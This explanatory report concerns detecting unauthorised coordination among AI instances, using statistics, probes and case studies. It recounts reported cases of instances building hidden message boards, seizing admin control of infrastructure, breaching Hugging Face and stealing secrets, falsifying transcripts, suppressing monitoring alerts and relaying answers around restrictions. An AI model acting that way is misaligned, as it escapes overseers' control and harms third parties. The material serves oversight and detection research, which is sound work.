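# Deciding when to act on uncertain evidence that AI instances are coordinating

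## What does a deployer have to decide when AI instances seem to be coordinating?

A company that uses an AI model (a *deployer*) often runs many copies of it at once. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier steps it works from. Instances of one model share weights, the numbers that training produced, so they have much the same abilities and habits. They do not automatically receive information about what the others are doing.

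Running many copies saves time and can improve the work. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product in which a team of agents, instances that can take actions and use tools, looks for bugs in each proposed software change in parallel, filters out false findings, and ranks the rest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the system on nearly every change to its own code and says that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also reports that in an earlier research system, where a lead instance split questions among several others, the group beat a single instance by 90.2% on an internal test, mainly because a group can use more computation on a problem. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends that several independent agents agree before a change goes through, because a single model may silently approve a fault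 that it cannot recognise.

Some of these deployments need the instances to work together, while in others having several instances is useful because they work separately. *Coordination* means that instances adjust their actions to one another towards a shared result. A *channel* is anything through which one instance can affect another, such as messages, shared files, a cache (a store of data kept for reuse) or even a market price. Engineers build many channels for other purposes and never think of them as ways to communicate.

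A deployer who notices instances making the same odd choice, or the same mistake at the same time, doesn't yet know the cause. The *coordination hypothesis* is the claim that coordination caused the pattern. Unless stated otherwise, "coordination" here means unauthorised coordination.

### Five explanations of a suspicious pattern

With enough instances, chance alone produces coincidences. A fleet of 200 contains 19,900 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of submitting the same strange answer on a given day, about two pairs will do so on an average day.

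Copies of a model can also behave alike because of a *common cause*. This is something they share, such as weights, a prompt or a task, that makes them act similarly without influencing one another. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked three language models to judge whether hardware designs written as code were correct, drawing five separate answers per design from each model. On 93–94% of items, all five answers were identical. Taking a majority vote therefore did not help, because each model repeated its errors. Shared information can have a similar effect. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that compete for a limited resource. If each agent decides by its own random draw, total demand stays predictable, but if all of them reason in the same way from the same history, they tend to move together and overload the resource. For code review, *The Specification as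 Quality Gate* (2026) argues that copies from one model family are especially prone to missing the same faults.

The instances may also be coordinating because an engineer told them to divide the work or check each other's findings, and the colleague who spots the pattern may not know this. Authorised teamwork leaves much the same traces as unauthorised coordination, such as messages, shared files and converging answers. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem and note that the line between useful cooperation and harmful collusion depends on context.

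Unauthorised coordination can begin through something as ordinary as a store for intermediate results. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four instances short arithmetic tasks and such a store. The instructions described it as attached to the instance's own workspace and never mentioned other instances. Two of the four each had half the information needed for a correct answer. In all 50 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instances read entries that others had written, and in 48 of them both members of the pair submitted the right answer. Two of the Google models never read another instance's entry. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and found broadly the same pattern. When the team kept the interface but gave each instance a private store, joint success fell from 49 and 47 of 50 runs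 in the two versions to none in either, which shows that the shared store was the channel. The team did not measure whether any instance wrote an entry *for* another, and nobody had forbidden reading others' entries, so the experiment leaves motive open.

Instances can also coordinate without sending each other anything. Suppose two players who cannot talk must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win only if the numbers match. Random choices match once in a hundred tries on average, but people often settle on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses this puzzle to introduce focal points, the options that each player expects the other to find obvious. It reports that language models often equal or beat people at such games, but do badly where the obvious answer depends on cultural nuance or common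 sense about numbers. Similarly, Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than competitive prices, without explicit communication.

This last kind of coordination is hard to tell from a common cause, since in both cases the instances agree without exchanging messages. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in the laboratory. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city, under three sets of rules. One group had only to give a valid answer, another earned a reward for matching a partner, and the last earned a reward for differing from the partner. Agreement under the first rule measures baseline similarity, and any change under the other two shows the subjects adjusting to what they expect of their partner. Copies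 of the same model matched 72% of the time when matching was rewarded, against 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. The copies were adjusting to each other, but some of their similarity remained even when it lost them the reward. A deployer who sees only the agreement, with no second set of rules to compare it with, cannot tell how much of it comes from baseline similarity and how much from adjustment.

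### Why proof is rarely available

Records are incomplete even when instances have left written messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI instances with no authorised way to communicate jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which is far more than most deployers will have when they first become suspicious. Even so, most of the transcripts lacked some of the instance's activity, and some messages were sent outside the copied board. The instances had also falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could tell, they did this only in small trials.

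The investigators also had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models identified in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

Access logs can also mislead more simply, by showing one instance reading another's data when the two aren't coordinating. In one such run by Abrahamsson and colleagues, two instances with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name, and the second instance's result overwrote the first's. The first instance read back 77 where it had written 52, noted that the value was wrong, and submitted its own answer.

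Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a deployer can read it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) treats this text as an imperfect explanation of behaviour and gives more weight to experiments that observe what agents choose. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a reason for caution in *COLOSSEUM*, where they gave groups of agents tasks with a known joint objective and compared the agents' messages with their choices. Some agents planned in writing to collude but then often picked harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

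The instances' choices alone do not show whether they are coordinating, either. Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion by how far a group's choices pull the result below what the same system achieves in normal operation. This is a sensible measure of damage, but a blind spot that all the instances share could lower the result just as much without any collusion. That is one reason to read the messages and actions together, as Nakamura and colleagues do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* still lists detecting unanticipated coordination from partial observations among the work it offers to fund.

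### Four choices and two mistakes

Meanwhile the instances are running, and the deployer has to do one of four things:

- *Continue and watch*: let the instances run unchanged while staff gather more evidence.
- *Separate*: cut the channels between the instances but let each one carry on working.
- *Pause*: stop the instances until someone decides to resume.
- *Redesign*: make lasting changes that remove the means or the motive to coordinate, for instance by abolishing a shared store or by no longer rewarding instances for agreeing.

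Idowu and colleagues propose similar measures, including disabling communication channels, withdrawing access to shared memory and temporarily excluding an agent, mostly as sanctions once someone has detected collusion. A deployer with only a suspicious pattern must consider these measures much earlier, and can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is acting against coordination that does not exist. *Missed coordination* is leaving the instances running unchanged when they are coordinating. Continuing to watch is also a choice, and it risks missed coordination.

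### An invented example: the code reviewers

In this invented example, a company runs 200 instances of one model to review software changes. The instances work in pairs. Both members of a pair examine the same change, and either can block it by objecting. To measure the instances' performance, the company plants 1,000 known faults a week among the changes and removes them before release.

Each instance alone misses 10% of the planted faults. If the two instances in a pair erred independently, both would miss a fault in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. The actual figure was 3% for months, then rose to 6% within a week, while the miss rate of single instances stayed at 10%. In that same week, the company updated the model and gave the instances a shared store for notes about the code.

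| | Independent errors | Past months | Latest week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that both reviewers miss, per 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Chance that one reviewer misses a fault, given that its partner did | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Chance is a poor explanation. If the true rate were still 3% and the planted faults resembled those of earlier weeks, 60 or more joint misses would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 weeks. The company also knows of no instruction that told reviewers to share their verdicts, which leaves the update and the store as possible explanations.

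The update could have produced the rise without any contact between the reviewers, by increasing the share of faults that every copy of the model misses while making each copy better at catching the rest. Suppose a share *s* of the faults is invisible to every copy, and each instance independently misses a share *q* of the rest. The individual miss rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*, and the joint miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*². With *s* at 2.4% and *q* at 7.8%, these rates are 10% and 3%, matching the past months. With *s* at 5.8% and *q* at 4.4%, the individual rate is still 10%, but the joint rate is 6%.

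The shared store of notes could also raise the joint miss rate to 6%. Suppose the old blind spots are unchanged, but in some reviews one instance now finds its partner's verdict in the notes and adopts it. A copied verdict misses a fault 10% of the time, as any single verdict does, so the individual miss rate stays the same. But in the reviews with copying, both instances miss a fault whenever the first one does. If copying happens in a share *c* of reviews, the joint miss rate is 0.10*c* + 0.03(1 − *c*), which reaches 6% when *c* is about 43%. The company authorised notes about the code, not shared verdicts, so this would be unauthorised coordination, even if the instances meant no harm.

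The stakes may be larger than the table indicates. Mahmud compared real bugs with artificial ones inserted into the same 42 hardware designs. Together, 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. If software reviewers behave similarly, more than 6% of the real faults may now be missed by both members of a pair.

The miss rates fit the update, the store or a mixture of the two equally well. Removing the store would bring the joint miss rate back to 3% if copying is the cause, but if the update is the cause, the reviewers would lose their notes and still miss 60 faults in every 1,000. Leaving everything in place is also risky, because instances that already share verdicts may come to share other things.

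## What happened when OpenAI saw early signs and let the runs continue?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced a real version of the code-review company's problem. Its staff saw several signs that instances meant to be kept apart were leaving one another messages, and each time staff let the work continue or soon restarted it. In July, instances broke into Hugging Face. Almost everything publicly known about these decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August 2026, and its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

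Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other instances. Each instance worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and in most training and testing OpenAI also meant to isolate the instances from one another. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and they communicated through it.

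### May: the first notes

On 12 May, an instance in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the store asking others to upload the file if they found it, though it wrote in its reasoning that this was unlikely to work. The next day, other instances began finding notes like this and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The instances did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for the store. OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed at the time.

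Around 26 May, an internal team saw an instance using the message board, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. This was stronger evidence than a rise in shared mistakes, because the team had seen the channel in use, but the runs continued. OpenAI has not named the team, and its August accounts don't explain whom the team told or why nobody stopped the runs.

Letting a *training* run continue carries an extra risk, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the runs that produced the research model. The frequency of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data with other instances, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall frequency would have missed this change. OpenAI did this analysis after the attack, using monitors it had improved with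 hindsight, so staff did not have these results in May.

### 27 June: "stopping is not required"

By late June, OpenAI was running the research model on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. On 26 June, instances gained administrator control of the package store, which let them change the store itself.

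On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that instances were using the store to post messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

By then, the responders had little reason to doubt that instances were communicating, but they still had to judge whether the communication was dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains no reasoning by OpenAI employees, so the grounds for the advice remain unknown. One plausible explanation is that the port sweep looked like part of the test, because ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking. The responders also seem to have missed the previous day's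 administrator takeover, since the earliest date OpenAI gives for staff finding it is 5 July.

### 5 to 8 July: a repair and a restart

Heavy use by the instances brought the store down late on 4 July. The next day, an alert led responders to discover the takeover. They took the store offline, revoked the instances' logins, blocked the flaw that had given them control, and rebuilt the store. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the store's developer. On 7 July, it restarted its cybersecurity tests.

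This would have been a quick and sensible response to an ordinary software flaw. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or understand why communication between instances mattered. They therefore fixed the software without asking whether the instances would look for another way to communicate.

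The instances regained internet access in the first minutes of 8 July (UTC) and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use, and it thinks this experience probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the instances. OpenAI's account mentions no decision by staff about the new board before 19 July.

### 11 to 13 July: the attack

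The best evidence about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of instances OpenAI had launched used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These instances exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

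Many instances were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were the 198, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The instances began working together on ways to cheat. OpenAI emphasises that they were searching for answers online, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answer the scorer required, but their written reasoning shows that they expected it to check *how* they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

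On 10 July, an instance posted working Hugging Face logins to the board. Instances obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, about two and a half days after the new board appeared. By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. A large share of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI still did not know that its instances were responsible.

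The division of labour is much stronger evidence of coordination than the number of attackers, which would not prove it alone. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one instance sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board during its active periods. Some instances volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. A common cause, such as being given similar impossible tasks, does not explain why instances would take on assigned roles or give up their own chances to help others. Of the 533 instances that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Some others refused, and OpenAI quotes instances whose written reasoning called the activity unethical.

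### How reliable are these figures?

Wijk and colleagues tested how complete their data was by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the instance that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the instances in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the main board. The transcripts have gaps, so they think they had a little over 90% of what those instances did there. The estimates of 1,200 participants and 70,000 messages are therefore unlikely to be far off.

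The 7% figure for falsified transcripts is less certain and probably too low, because the AI classifier that found these cases missed at least one that the investigators knew about from other evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an instance appeared to run one command but had run another. In the cases the investigators examined, the instances reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer and never about fooling people. That is somewhat reassuring about motive, but a falsified record misleads human investigators too.

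One of the investigators' AI helpers left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also warn that these helpers tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever instance they were reading about, which may have made the attackers look more honest or better coordinated than they were. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after instances had gained further control over the store's systems, so the investigators could not rule out that some messages had changed.

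OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had blocked access to the research model, so they could not question it. For a deployer, the most important limit is that the agreed scope excluded the events of May and OpenAI's handling of the incident. No independent party has published an examination of the decisions to let the runs continue.

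### 19 July: the alert that led to a shutdown

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data.

A security alert about unusual use of accounts connected with the package store finally led OpenAI to its own instances. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, instances read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

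On 20 July, OpenAI matched logins found in its own investigation to ones stolen from Hugging Face. It blocked ExploitGym entirely that day and disabled 311 areas of the store that instances had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version that they had missed.

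### What would stopping on 27 June have changed?

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much a stop in June would have disrupted its work. As a rough guide, OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. Stopping in June would have taken staff time and delayed information about the models' capabilities that OpenAI needs to design safeguards. But the model most involved was not awaiting release. After the attack, the company paused training of its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which OpenAI says brought "significant cost and delays" to its research. Pausing ExploitGym for a few days in June would almost certainly have been less disruptive.

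That comparison is a little unfair to the on-call staff, because it includes only the alert that turned out to matter. Stopping work after every similar alert would also halt harmless runs, and OpenAI has not said how many such alerts its staff receive.

The benefit of stopping depends on what staff would have done next. Ending that one run would not have been enough, because other instances used the same store and the administrator accounts created the day before would have remained. A closer inspection might have found those accounts, kept instances from controlling the store for the following week, and prevented the outage of 4 July. It might still not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. After OpenAI's repair in July, instances built a new board the day after the tests restarted, and the same repair in June could have failed just as quickly.

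To have a good chance of preventing the attack, OpenAI needed to keep the tests stopped until it had removed the instances' ways of communicating, or at least restart them with someone watching for a new board. The decision to restart on 7 July therefore looks more serious than the advice of 27 June. By July, OpenAI had already accepted the disruption of stopping and had found an administrator takeover. Waiting longer would only have delayed testing by some more days.

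OpenAI had no way on either date to undo what the model had already learned. Stopping in late May might have limited what it learned after that, because some training remained.

### What could the responders have known?

Responders could have learned quite a lot by talking to colleagues and looking more closely at the store. But nobody on 27 June could have known that hundreds of instances would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, so it would be unfair to blame responders for not predicting the target or the scale. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation, so they had no earlier example to learn from.

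| | Internal team, late May | On-call responders, 27 June | Leaders of the response, 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances were using a message board | Knew | Knew | Did not know |
| Instances were getting past network limits | Had seen forbidden internet access | Knew the store was a stepping stone to other systems | Did not grasp what the internet access meant |
| Instances had administrator control of the store | Had not happened yet | Apparently did not know | Knew |

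The May sighting would have been especially useful to the on-call responders. The first note came from an instance looking for a protein database, more than six weeks before the port sweep. Responders who knew this would have had good reason to think that the behaviour came from the model and would return in other settings. Without it, they might have taken a message board that appeared during a hacking test for a peculiarity of the test.

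The leaders of the July response had found the most alarming single fact, the administrator takeover, but did not know about the communication that had helped instances share what they learned. If someone had combined what all three groups already knew on 5 July, OpenAI would have had a strong case for delaying the restart.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in a companion piece published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both of OpenAI's wordings fit, since the May team and the June responders saw the board and the runs continued, while the July leaders did not know about it.

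OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before instances breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company does not report how often the system would flag harmless work. OpenAI also used knowledge of the attack to improve the monitors in its later review. If the current system benefited from those improvements, it could recognise the July activity more easily than a monitor built in June could have.

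California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that instances it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If instances did that during another incident, responders might not get even the incomplete warning that OpenAI's staff had on 27 June.

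California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

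## How much does a sign of coordination prove?

A sign is evidence of coordination only if it appears more often when instances coordinate than when they don't. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the sign if the instances are coordinating, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are not. If the ratio is 1, the sign should not change anyone's estimate of whether the instances are coordinating, however striking it looks.

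The ratio alone does not tell a deployer how probable coordination is. That also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how often coordination occurs in comparable deployments, before anyone has seen a sign. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

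A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

For the code reviewers, the likelihood ratio depends heavily on what "not coordinating" includes. In the latest week, pairs of reviewers jointly missed 60 of the 1,000 planted faults. That is 6%, the rate that copied verdicts could produce, against 3% in past months. Each joint miss is therefore twice as probable under copying as under no change, and each fault that at least one reviewer caught is slightly less probable (94% against 97%). Multiplying these ratios over all 1,000 faults gives a likelihood ratio of about 170,000, which looks like proof of copying when the only alternative considered is that nothing has changed.

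But the 170,000 counts only against the possibility that nothing changed. That week's model update could have produced the same 6% without any copying, and the likelihood ratio between copying and the update is exactly 1. Ten more weeks of the same figures would leave it at 1.

To get a useful likelihood ratio, the company has to estimate how often an update would raise the joint miss rate this much without any copying. Suppose 20% of updates would, and copying would do so in 60% of cases. The rise then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company had put the chance of copying at 10% beforehand, it should now put it at 25%. These percentages are invented, but a real company could estimate the first one by running earlier versions of the model on the same planted faults.

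### Why agreement is weak evidence

A shared wrong answer looks more suspicious than a shared right one, because two reviewers can both be right simply by being careful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

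Suppose coordinating models would always give the same wrong answer. If errors were random, a match in the smaller set would have a likelihood ratio of 3. At the measured rate, the ratio is 1/0.60, or about 1.7. In the larger set, the ratio falls from about 8 to 2.4.

Some pairs of models were far more alike than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Someone who saw such close agreement in a deployment might well have suspected that the models were in contact.

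Those models are old, but the problem probably persists. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, a shared error has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15 as evidence of coordination.

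All these figures compare different models, and copies of one model are even more alike. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks. One task was code review, with 357 short programs, 157 of which contained a deliberate fault. Each model judged every item several times, with some randomness in its sampling. Li and Hai then estimated how correlated the errors were between two sets of judgments, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. For repeated samples of one model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. For freely downloadable models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

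In the statistical model that Li and Hai use, if two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their correlation is 0.84, about 6% of faults get past both. The 6% joint miss rate that worried the code-review company is therefore quite ordinary for two copies of the same model. But the company's own reviewers had a joint miss rate of 3% for months, so it still needs to explain the increase.

Adding more copies barely helps. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent votes a set of *N* correlated votes is worth:

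effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate rough quantities and found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two draws from the same model. Thirty draws were worth 1.1 independent ones, and the formula also gives 1.1 for 200 draws.

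Using different models makes a panel's votes only slightly more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models used as judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong answers on those items came from a shared habit of seeing a contradiction where there was none. A deployer who only compared the results with chance would mistake shared errors like these for overwhelming evidence of collusion.

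The same error can make a result look statistically significant. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined 1,000 votes that ten models cast on 100 pairs of answers. Counting every vote as independent gave a test score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but counting each pair once gave only 1.52.

A deployer should check whether the fleet agrees more than unconnected copies of the model do on the same items, which is a better comparison than chance. In the estimation study, two draws from a model were alike because their errors on each question were skewed in the same direction. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the draws had almost no correlation (between −0.010 and +0.032).

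Some signs are much stronger because a common cause is very unlikely to produce them. Shared weights can lead two instances to the same wrong answer, but not to a random number that only one of them received. A guess at a random six-digit code would be right about once in a million attempts, so if a reviewer quoted a code that appeared only in its partner's instructions, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that information had passed between the two. It would not show that they had done anything unauthorised, since the company allows reviewers to share notes.

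### The wiki posts: one dataset, two possible mistakes

In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents that described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research began writing on a small German wiki. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, made this public on 4 September. The agents had posted about 18,000 times over six weeks, sharing answers to timed research questions and a way around a network restriction. The case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

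The collective quoted many posts but did not test for coordination statistically. Murtuza (2026) tried to do so with the public data in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, a single-author preprint, using a permutation test. The plan was to list pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and count how many pairs came from two different agents. The count is then repeated many times, each time with the agents' names randomly shuffled among the edits. If agents were responding to one another, the real count should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

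The code guaranteed the first result by keeping only pairs from different agents when it built the list. The count was therefore at its maximum, all 2,286,667 pairs, before the test began. Any shuffle would give some pairs the same name twice and so lower the count. The p-value of about 0.0005 would normally mean that shuffling produces such a high count only about once in 2,000 tries, but here it was meaningless because 0.0005 is the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

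This test would have indicated coordination on any busy wiki, including one where no agent ever read another's posts, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Murtuza noticed the problem only because the number of pairs from different agents exactly equaled the total number of pairs.

For the corrected test, he built the list without looking at the names. Of its 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (89%) came from different agents, which was fewer than in the shuffled data. Agents followed their own edits more often than chance would predict, whether he included every agent or only the busiest. He concluded that the main pattern was single agents building long pages of links in bursts.

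He had also left out eight pages, such as the welcome page, that nearly every visiting agent edits regardless of what the others are doing. Including them raises the number of pairs to 556,513 and the share from different agents to 95%. Popular pages are also a common cause, and a few could have dominated the result.

The posts show that the agents were not working alone, though someone who stopped at the corrected test might have decided that they were. Murtuza counted 4,320 edits, 32% of those he analysed, that used the language of passing on information, such as "relay", "cohort" and the numbers of question rounds. His first attempt at this count had also gone wrong, because he had searched for everyday words like "message" and "reply" and found only 33 edits.

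The figure of 4,320 is rough. Murtuza checked a sample of 132 of these edits, and each contained at least one of the more telling terms, but the check doesn't measure how many relay posts the search missed. Still, the quoted posts leave little doubt that relaying happened.

An investigator could thus have made either mistake with the same data. The circular test would have raised a false alarm in a deployment without coordination, and its conclusion was correct here only by chance. The corrected test was sound, but an investigator relying on it could have missed coordination, because an agent that relays answers may also edit its own pages in bursts. Bursts are about as probable with coordination as without it, so their likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. Murtuza also cautions that this kind of test has limited power to detect moderate coordination when there are hundreds of agents.

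### Looking inside the model

Deployers who control the model's weights can also get evidence from its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. A *probe* is a small program trained to use these numbers to distinguish two groups, such as agents that are colluding and agents that are not. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't access its activations, so the code-review company could use a probe only if it ran the model itself.

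*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. In the basic version, four agents discuss a decision and vote, and in half of the runs two of them have secret instructions to steer the vote. The researchers trained probes on these discussions, then applied them without further training to six new kinds of task and to a blackjack game in which one agent hides information about the cards in ordinary table talk.

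The results are AUROC scores, which measure the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen colluding run than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. All four models reached 1.00 on the basic version. The table gives the best of five scoring methods for each model on the new tasks. GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable colluding runs in three of the six new tasks, so its combined figure covers only the other three.

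| Model | New tasks together | Sabotaging code review | Sabotaging software release | Blackjack signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 (three tasks) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are good results, especially for the hidden signals in blackjack, but a deployer has to choose a method before knowing which will work. On Qwen3-32B, taking the highest single-agent score gives 1.00 for code review but 0.32 for software release, which is worse than chance.

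AUROC is also a poor guide to how a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best method on Llama caught 38% of colluding runs in the new tasks, which implies a likelihood ratio of 38. But there were only 36 honest runs, so a 1% threshold allowed no false alarms. An actual false-alarm rate as high as 8% could still produce none in 36 runs, and the likelihood ratio would then be about 5.

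#### Colluding, or merely told to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) checked this by adding agents that receive the instruction and refuse.

In the main experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence supported one of the options. In 1,000 runs, some agents had a private instruction to push the other option without being noticed. In 300 more, agents had the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided against it, and they refused in the private channel. Other runs included other innocent behavior that looked similar, such as agents coordinating privately for an honest reason. The researchers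 scored each run before the vote, because afterwards a detector can succeed just by checking who voted for the wrong option.

A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). The researchers rebuilt another published type of detector, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no special instruction. A colluder was therefore 4.6 times as likely to be flagged as an agent with no special instruction (a likelihood ratio of 88/19), but only 1.04 times as likely as a refuser (88/85).

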